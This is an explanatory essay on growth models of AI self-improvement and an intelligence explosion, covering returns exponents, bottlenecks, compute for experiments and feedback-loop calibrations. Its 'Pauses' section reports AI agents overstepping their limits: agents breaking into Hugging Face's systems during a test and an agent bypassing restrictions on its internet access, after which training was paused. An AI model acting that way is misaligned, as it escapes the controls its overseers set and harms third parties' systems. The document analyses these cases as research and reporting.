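In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement will make the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate and cause a break in human history. He argues that predictions of such an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions with too little support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides the support needed. Diminishing returns are one of his five reasons for doubt.

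Bostrom considers the possibility that AI gets easier to improve as it advances. He suggests that machine ability has doubled about every 18 months. If a fixed amount of human effort produced this growth, the difficulty of adding each unit of ability must have fallen in inverse proportion to total ability. Once AI supplied the effort, ability would grow at a rate proportional to its square (A²) and become infinite at a finite date. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that fifty years of hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so difficulty has probably been rising.

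Bostrom's inference also assumes that human effort stayed fixed, which it didn't. If ability grows at rate g and effort at rate h, the same reasoning gives p = 2 − h/g. If effort doubled every 18 months, as ability did, difficulty would be constant and p would be 1, while effort that doubled every year would give p = 0.5.

But diminishing returns alone don't show that growth would slow. In a blog post, Thorstad argued that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling must steadily fall even when AI does all the research. The papers example is a counterexample, because each doubling needs 50 per cent more work than the last but takes 25 per cent less time. Thorstad doesn't make this mistake in his academic paper, where he treats diminishing returns as an obstacle to explosive growth and asks for evidence that it can be overcome.

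The estimates of ρ are meant to provide that evidence, because they already include the rising difficulty of research. Five of the six central values are above 1, but the range for the most relevant field extends below 1. Thorstad's historical evidence also has a weakness, because whether intelligence has shown diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does for chess ratings. His objection is therefore a reason not to assume that p ≥ 1, but it doesn't establish that p is below 1.

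### Fizzle, explosion and what lies between

If p could take any value, it would be very unlikely to equal exactly 1, a result economists call a knife-edge case. In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AI systems improving themselves should either "flatline or blow up", because a steady rise in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

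Within the family dA/dt = kA^p, only p = 1 gives exponential growth forever, but values of p near 1 give roughly exponential growth over a limited period. With k at 0.7 and a starting stock of 1, the stock after ten years is 700 if p is 0.98, 1,097 if p is 1, and 1,884 if p is 1.02. An exponential curve describes all three cases fairly well through about ten doublings.

AI labour can grow quickly at first even if its growth eventually fizzles. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the ratio ρ is 0.7, which makes p equal to 0.57, and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI labour grows about thirtyfold in ten months. They compare this very roughly with a year's growth in the capacity of leading AI systems when they wrote, including the contribution of new hardware. If ρ is 3, five doublings take about 73 days, and the model gives infinitely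 many within 81 days. The exponent determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but the starting rate may matter more for what happens in the first year.

People might also deliberately keep growth close to exponential. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments and companies might restrict AI research when progress seems too fast and relax the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened lockdowns as COVID infection rates rose and fell. Policymakers could even aim for a constant growth rate, which would make growth look exponential even though the underlying process wasn't.

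Ord challenges a different part of the argument, the assumption that growth must follow a power of A. He considers

dA/dt = kA ln A

The growth rate, k ln A, rises without limit, so growth is faster than exponential. To solve the equation, let B = ln A. Then dB/dt = kB, which makes B itself grow exponentially, and

A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

This is double-exponential growth. If the stock starts at 1,000 units and initially grows at 0.7 a year, it is 95 times as large after five years, about 1,250 times after seven and about 184,000 times after ten. By then it is far larger than it would be under exponential growth, but it is finite at every date.

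A ln A differs from p = 1.2 in how quickly the doubling times shrink. With p = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total. With A ln A, the nth doubling (starting from a stock of two) takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and these times have no finite total, as with Moravec's cycles. Ord's general test is to add up the time needed for each small gain, dA/f(A), where f(A) is the speed of growth at stock A. If the total from the starting stock to infinity is finite, growth is singular. By this test, growth is singular with A(ln A)² but not with A ln A.

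Ord also says this equation could arise if each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A, because they learn a little from one another. Multiplying each researcher's contribution by A gives A ln A. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form in 2003 and thought it more plausible than higher powers of A, because a finite world couldn't contain infinite knowledge.

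Ord concedes that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this kind. A little duplication of effort, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, could push growth out of it. He thinks the zone becomes much wider once the model includes a minimum generation time. His argument undermines only the inference from accelerating growth to a singularity. It doesn't make a constant growth rate more likely, since growth at a rate of A ln A is faster than any exponential.

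That inference is common, and measurements can't easily test it. Under A ln A, a 1 per cent rise in the stock raises the speed of growth by about 1 + 1/ln A per cent. The measured exponent would therefore be about 1.14 at a stock of 1,000 and 1.07 at a stock of one million. Anyone who measured 1.14 while the stock was growing at a rate of 0.7 a year, and assumed the exponent would stay the same, would predict an infinite stock in about ten years. Ord concludes that an exponent above 1 over some range is only limited evidence for explosive growth, because the outcome depends on what happens at every later level of A.

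### When AI engineers replace human ones

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, connects these forms of growth to who does the engineering. While humans design AI, its level A grows according to

dA/dt = kIA

where I is the intelligence of the human engineers. Since I is fixed, growth is exponential at the rate kI. When A reaches I, AI systems become the better engineers and take over. Their own level replaces I in the equation:

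dA/dt = kA²

This is the case p = 2, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In this model, human engineers produce exponential growth before AI starts improving itself.

To illustrate, Kendiukhov measures A by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of 0.46 a year. If human intelligence starts at a hundred times AI's level, AI catches up in about ten years. The singularity follows 1/0.46, or about 2.16, years later. Misjudging the starting gap by a factor of ten shifts the catch-up date by only five years.

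The outcome depends far more on the exponent, which Kendiukhov also varies. If the growth rate at the handover is still 0.46, an exponent of 1.2 moves the singularity from 2.16 to 10.8 years after the handover. If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, the equation becomes kA ln A and no singularity occurs.

In Jones's terms, an exponent of 2 means λ = 1 and β = 0, so no effort is wasted and ideas never get harder to find. The same assumption about ideas applies in the human phase, where a fixed level of engineering talent improves AI by the same percentage every year. In reality, research budgets and workforces have grown. Kendiukhov notes that we can't predict what happens after the handover from the current trend, because for any observed growth rate and any value of I, some value of k will fit. He suggests watching for acceleration before AI reaches the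 human level, since the handover probably won't be instantaneous.

### Joining the software and hardware loops

Exponential growth is even harder to sustain when compute can grow too. In the hardware loop, operators spend part of the revenue from their AI systems on more chips. If software doubles the work each chip does and the price of that work stays the same, operators earn twice as much per chip. The growth rate of compute is then proportional to S. If S rises without limit, so does that growth rate, and r can't stay constant.

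This is true even if humans find all the software improvements. Suppose compute initially grows at 0.35 a year and software efficiency improves at a steady 0.3 a year. The growth rate of AI labour then rises from 0.65 a year at the start to 1.87 after five years and 7.3 after ten.

If AI systems also do the software research, the effects reinforce each other. Take the case in which each loop by itself is exactly exponential, with λ and β both equal to 1:

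dC/dt = aSC

dS/dt = bCS

With S fixed, compute grows exponentially. With C fixed, software efficiency does. Now let both vary, starting at 1, with a and b both 0.35. C and S remain equal, so each follows dS/dt = 0.35S², which has the solution

S(t) = 1/(1 − 0.35t)

AI labour, the product of the two, is 2.4 times its starting level after one year, 11 times after two and 64 times after two and a half. It becomes infinite after 2.86 years. The two exponential loops together produce singular growth, much as the population and technology loops do in Kremer's model.

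This result does not hold if software efficiency approaches a ceiling, because the growth rate of compute then settles at a higher but constant level. It also fails if the price of AI work falls as fast as software improves, because each chip then earns no more than before and the growth rate of compute stays constant, much as growth does in Hanson's model.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model, a network of research sectors in which progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. It includes both technological feedback, in which discoveries in one field help research in another, and economic feedback, in which higher output funds larger research budgets. Growth accelerates without outside help if the two together overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

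Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain exponential growth can therefore sustain it together. Suppose chip production is fixed, there is no economic feedback, and AI systems improve both software and chip design, with benefits that multiply. If each doubling of cumulative research brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance, AI labour doubles 1.2 times. With either kind of research alone, growth would slow because the ratio is below 1, but the combined ratio is above 1.

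Past chip research has been far more productive than the example assumes. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that, between 2006 and 2022, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about five times for every doubling of cumulative GPU research, though they warn that this may be too high. The chip loop also takes much longer than the software loop.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. The date depends on these automation assumptions as well as on the growth equations. A minimum generation time would rule out the singularity. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

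## Inputs that do not grow with AI

AI labour can keep multiplying at a constant rate only if everything else that AI research needs multiplies with it. Suppose an improvement to an AI model takes a researcher 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 90 days of that work instantly. The researcher still needs 10 days for the rest, and so can complete ten improvements in the time that one used to take. Making AI even better at its part of the work can't raise that number.

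If AI does a share a of the work, and does it x times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/x)

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the part of a job that AI can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast as people, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the job goes 9.2 times as fast, which is close to the limit of 10, so further speed adds little. Raising AI's share of the work to 99 per cent raises the limit to 100.

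The tenfold limit is too high if people can't switch tasks. If ten people on a team of 100 do the work that AI can't, and the other 90 can't help them, the team finishes no more projects than before. But the limit is too low if the team can get the same result with more of the work that AI does and less of the work that people do, for instance by having AI try a hundred designs instead of having people think hard about five.

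### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written here as ε. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If ε is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If ε is infinite, a unit of one input can always replace a fixed amount of the other.

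Let H be an input that stays fixed, such as human judgement, and let w be the weight of AI labour, between 0 and 1. The standard formula for research output R is

R = [wA^ρ + (1 − w)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

In the table, A and H both start at 1, w is 0.5, and only A grows.

| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Output when A grows 100-fold | Output when A grows a million-fold | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
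| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,500 | none |
| infinite | 50.5 | 500,000 | none |

The fixed input is a bottleneck in the strict sense, meaning that it caps output, only if ε is below 1. If ε is 1 or higher, a shortage of that input slows research but never stops its growth.

When ε is 1, the formula becomes R = A^w × H^(1−w). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this version to research in general, with cognitive labour as one input and physical labour and equipment as the other. It sets w at 0.7 because pay makes up around 70 per cent of spending on research and development. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour then raises research effort 25-fold.

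AI companies spend more of their money on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If w is one third, the same increase raises research effort only 4.6-fold.

The weight also changes the returns exponent. With AI labour as the only research input, p was 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much a larger workforce helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a second, fixed input and ε = 1, it becomes

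p = 1 + wλ − β

The earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, gave accelerating growth with p = 1.2. If w is 0.7, p falls to 1.02 and growth is almost exactly exponential. If w is one third, p is 0.8 and growth slows. If ε is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling and p falls towards 1 − β, or 0.6, as though the research workforce had stopped growing.

### Human judgement

Some research tasks may stay with people even after AI does most of the others. The most common suggestion is judging which ideas are worth pursuing, which researchers call taste.

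Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the limit this would impose if people can move to whatever AI can't do. If L researchers concentrate on the remaining share of tasks, 1 − a, research effort can't exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−ε))

With a at 90 per cent and fixed proportions, this gives the tenfold limit again. But models of AI-driven growth usually set ε between 0.5 and 0.67. At 0.5 the limit is a hundredfold, and at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, about 370-fold. Human-only tasks may therefore be a much looser constraint than the simple example implies, as long as AI has taken over nearly all other tasks.

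The limit also rises as AI learns more tasks. Tadepalli estimates this effect from METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit about 11-fold. The estimate assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI, so it counts a five-minute decision about which experiment to run as automated. If tasks that need judgement are hard for AI even when they are short, the human-only share will shrink more slowly.

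There is little direct evidence on judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by its models and by human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This suggests that at least some research judgement can be automated, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

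When AI systems learn new tasks, the same chips cover more kinds of work, but the amount of AI labour doesn't increase. Total research effort can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour. In 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, the growth of software efficiency was a tighter limit than the tasks that only humans could do. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

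### Compute for experiments

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips for experiments doesn't, most of the researchers may have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

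Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace experimental compute. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the more easily the two inputs replace each other, the more firms should have shifted towards compute:

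ln(compute per employee) = constant + ε × ln(wage / price of compute)

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a firm uses about three times as much of it per employee if ε = 0.5, and a hundred times as much if ε = 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated ε at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this evidence, research labour can easily replace compute, and a shortage of chips wouldn't cap progress.

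Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As models grow, each such experiment uses more compute, so a falling price per operation doesn't make it cheaper. Adding this to the equation gives

ln(compute per employee) = constant + ε × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − ε) × ln(training compute)

If ε is 0, each employee needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, so compute per employee rises in step with training compute, regardless of prices. The estimate of ε in this version of the model was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

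Both versions start from the fact that the firms' spending shifted from people towards compute. If the relevant input is raw compute, its price was falling, so firms were replacing labour with a cheaper input. If the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, their price was rising faster than wages, yet firms spent a growing share on them, which suggests firms couldn't do without them.

The data can't show which version is right, mainly because nobody outside the firms knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. Epoch AI's figures imply that research used nine times as much compute as final training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of ε, but a change in the ratio over time would. Assuming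 a fixed ratio also makes research compute rise in step with training compute, which is almost what the second version is supposed to test.

The other data are rough too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks.

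They see a point in favour of each version. The data for raw compute are better, but if that version were correct, including training compute shouldn't have changed the answer so much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test: giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. As a cheaper substitute, they propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

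### Working round a shortage of experiments

More or better researchers might need fewer experiments. They could discard weak ideas before testing them, design each test to answer several questions, and run small tests whose results predict what happens in large models. If tests on a model a thousandth the size of a frontier model are informative enough, the compute for one full-sized experiment could run a thousand small ones.

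In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant advantage of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck. Running a thousand times as many experiments gives a large one-time gain, but growth after that is under the same constraint. AI researchers would escape it only if they kept learning more from each unit of compute, without limit. More efficient software doesn't automatically help, because it improves the frontier model as much as the experiments, so researchers still need the same fraction of a frontier run.

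Small experiments can also miss much of the benefit of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have made pretraining about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If improvements work mainly in large models, faster research with a fixed stock of chips eventually produces algorithms that nobody has enough compute to use.

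But the same pattern could result from how companies have chosen to do research. They expected more compute every year, so they looked for methods that suit large models and had little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other kinds of methods, and past data can't show how much they would find.

### Data, power and cooling

Data could hold back AI in a similar way, although researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on it. Some analysts attribute most algorithmic progress to better data. Others argue that new algorithms mainly extract more from the data companies already have, so a shortage is less likely. The disagreement remains unresolved because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data.

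AI may help more with some types of data than with others. Filtering out poor-quality text before training seems to give a company only a one-time gain. But AI systems could help create tasks for later systems to practise on, especially tasks whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while other abilities lag behind for lack of data. AI labour would then grow quickly for research on algorithms and much more slowly for most other jobs.

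Electricity and cooling limit how much computation a data centre can perform. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) converts such engineering limits into upper bounds on the speed of self-improvement. It also uses a physical limit, Landauer's limit, which is the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so each operation at its rated speed uses roughly a hundred million times as much. An operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that ratio suggests, but Landauer's limit does not constrain AI in the near term.

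Power supply is a more immediate constraint. If a site can't get more electricity, its compute grows only as fast as chips become more energy-efficient. But a fixed power supply doesn't limit how much useful work software gets from each computation, so it rules out singular growth only if software gains run out too.

Local opposition can also keep new sites from opening. It ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to reporting by The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is much less than the roughly $730 billion that analysts expected large companies to invest in 2026 alone, so opposition had redirected or delayed some construction without stopping the overall expansion.

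### When AI can do all the essential work

Even an economy without human bottlenecks may grow only as fast as its compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, must expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more accessory work, which might include fine dining or literature. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any job with enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some accessory work.

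From then on, a worker's labour is worth as much as the compute needed to do the same job. Human labour adds a fixed amount to a growing total, and output grows at the same rate as compute, g_C.

If AI also does the science, output grows faster than compute. Ideas get harder to find at the rate β, so knowledge can grow steadily only at g_C/β. Output depends on knowledge multiplied by compute, so its growth rate is

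g_C × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows at 0.3 a year and β is 0.5, knowledge grows at 0.6 and output at 0.9, which is fast exponential growth but not an explosion.

The result depends on two assumptions absent from the earlier feedback loops. In Restrepo's model, the compute needed for each job settles at a fixed level, so software eventually stops improving. Compute also grows at a rate set outside the model. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on compute at a constant price, more knowledge would finance faster growth in compute. Knowledge would eventually rise in proportion to C^(1/(1 + β)), so the amount of compute added per year would rise in proportion to C^(1 + 1/(1 + β)). That power is above 1, so compute would become infinite at a finite date. Restrepo's finding that growth stays exponential therefore relies on the assumption that compute grows exponentially.

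In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) is more concerned with how long it takes to automate the last essential tasks, which he compares to the weak links of a chain. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors per user as they did in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

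*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts this argument into a model of the American economy. It calculates that private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Better machines for the same tasks would have helped little, because the tasks left to people would have held back total output. The calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

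Their projections combine weak links with automated research. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, compared with about 2 per cent over the past 150 years. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. Growth speeds up for decades in both cases and explodes only if the last weak links disappear. The figures are preliminary and describe the whole economy, which contains many more tasks than AI research does.

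### Growth spurts

Progress can accelerate for a while even if AI helps with only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages, which use 90 and 10 units of compute, and AI can improve only the larger one. AI halves the compute needed for that stage in the first year, and each later halving takes a quarter less time than the one before.

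| Halving | Time taken (months) | Overall efficiency afterwards | Growth rate of efficiency (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 2nd | 9 | 3.1 | 0.70 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 4.7 | 0.76 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 6.4 | 0.73 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 7.8 | 0.63 |
| 6th | 2.8 | 8.8 | 0.49 |

During the first three halvings, overall progress speeds up, and someone who extended the trend would predict explosive growth. Progress then slows, even though AI improves its own stage faster than ever, because the other stage makes up most of the remaining cost. Efficiency can't rise more than tenfold unless AI starts to improve that stage too.

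A spurt also ends if the part that AI improves has little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as they are when making existing models run faster. Designs for new kinds of models are harder to check, so AI might help less with them. If AI overcomes one such obstacle after another, successive spurts could look like one long period of exponential growth.

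### Why early growth doesn't reveal a ceiling

The equation given earlier for growth that levels off applies if, say, a fixed electricity supply can run at most K units of AI labour. It can also be written as

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

Its solution is called the logistic curve. To find it, let u = 1/A. Since du/dt = −(1/A²)(dA/dt), the equation becomes

du/dt = −r(u − 1/K)

The gap between u and 1/K therefore shrinks exponentially at the rate r. Writing out that solution and turning u back into A gives

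A(t) = K / [1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−rt)]

The table starts with 1,000 units and r = 0.7, and compares two ceilings with unlimited growth.

| Years | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 100 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,108 | 8,166 | 8,166 |
| 5 | 32,085 | 33,105 | 33,115 |
| 10 | 523,000 | 1,085,000 | 1,097,000 |
| 15 | 973,000 | 26.6 million | 36.3 million |

After five years the stock has grown more than thirtyfold, and the lower ceiling has made it only 3 per cent smaller than it would otherwise be. Estimates of AI labour are far too imprecise to detect that difference. The growth rate is no better a guide to the ceiling, because it barely falls while the stock is far below it.

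By the time the growth rate has halved, the stock has less than one doubling left. Even a clear slowdown doesn't prove a ceiling exists, because growth also slows when p is below 1, but it never stops. Evidence about a ceiling has to come from studying the inputs themselves, such as the power a grid can supply.

### Pauses

The model also assumes that a constant share of AI labour goes into making more AI. People choose that share, and in 2026 AI companies lowered it on purpose.

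During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

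OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. Pausing training slows the growth of AI labour, while pausing the use of existing models also removes labour that was already in use.

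Companies can also raise the share of their research compute used to run AI systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share it used to run AI coding systems internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

A single short pause has little lasting effect on an exponential process. If r is 0.7 and all growth stops for two weeks, the stock of AI labour stays 2.7 per cent smaller than it would have been and reaches each later level two weeks late. Repeated pauses lower the average growth rate. An industry that stopped for half of every year would halve its average r to 0.35, and AI labour would double every two years instead of every year. If only one company stopped, its competitors could keep expanding and might buy the chips it would have used.

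## What measurements up to late 2026 show

The steady rise in AI capability over the years doesn't prove that AI is helping to build AI, because companies have also been adding people and chips at exponential rates. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by about two-thirds a year, which means efficiency roughly tripled. If tripling the research effort each year is enough to triple efficiency each year, people and chips could account for all of that progress without any contribution from AI.

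To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know how much of the research AI does. They also need to know how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, because AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up progress much if something else were limiting it.

### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, compute and every other outside input stayed constant. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. To test for it, they multiply the elasticities along the feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input.

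Let E be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability takes half as much training compute. With constant elasticities, research effort R improves it as in Jones's equation:

dE/dt = δR^λE^(1−β)

As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises AI capability by v per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort by u per cent. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency then raises research effort by uv per cent, and the returns exponent is

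p = 1 − β + λuv

Progress accelerates by itself if p is above 1, which means

(λ/β) × u × v > 1

The earlier formula, p = 1 + λ − β, applies when uv = 1, the case in which AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency. While people do part of the work, uv may be much lower.

The left-hand side of the condition is the strength of the loop. A strength of 1 gives exponential growth with no outside help. A loop can pass this threshold one year and fall below it later, so the exponential growth can be temporary.

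### What the data say about each factor

The first factor, λ/β, is the return to research. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, this factor equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort includes people, chips for experiments and AI systems that work on research. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of spending, assuming that companies spend where it helps most.

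If staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, and chips account for the rest and grow 3.3-fold, research effort grows threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both effort and efficiency grow threefold, which implies a return to research of 1. They don't know the spending shares, and they found no data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research.

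The third factor, v, is the one they consider best measured. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. In past models, 2.7 times as much training compute went with a rise of about 6.5 points. The calibration assumes that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency has the same effect. (The factor is 2.7, or e, because they define capability as e^ECI, so that each extra point multiplies it by e. Another scale would change u and v in opposite directions and leave their product the same.)

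With these two values, the loop reaches the threshold when u is 1/6.5, or 0.154. To reach it, one more ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on u, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from what engineers say. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

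The table shows how the result depends on the reported gain. The first two rows use the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 11.7-fold | 15% | 1.00 |

At a strength of 0.56, progress would continue but slow down if outside inputs stopped growing. With λ and β both at 0.6, the returns exponent p would be 0.74.

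### How much the calibration can bear

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only the tasks people do, which are one part of research. If labour has a weight of one third, as in the earlier example, making people four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.19.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that u has been increasing, and their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

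The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold for pretraining at small scale to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. The threshold would be higher if research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, which may well be the case given how quickly OpenAI has expanded the share of its research compute that runs coding systems.

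The value of v assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. The evidence that better algorithms help most in large models counts against this, because an efficiency gain would then add fewer points when the stock of chips is fixed. If it added half as many, the threshold would be 31 per cent.

Another way to estimate u, without surveys, is to treat a more capable model as equivalent to having more AI researchers. Estimates based on a 2023 study imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more researchers. Multiplying this percentage by AI's share of research spending gives u. Even at 30 per cent, AI systems would have to account for half of all research spending before the loop reached the threshold, and at 15 per cent the loop would fall short even if they accounted for all of it. But the estimate combines two old studies that used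 different tasks and different models.

The calibration also leaves out economic feedback loops. If better AI earns more revenue and the revenue buys more chips, that loop adds to the strength of the research loop. With the research loop at 0.56, the economic loops would have to add another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated them, and note that investors, rather than customers, still provide most of the money AI companies spend.

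Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, described the calibration in a note for METR as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find none convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

### How much of the work AI does

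AI companies have much better data on their own research than outsiders do, and in 2026 they began to publish some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80 per cent figure counts lines of code that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

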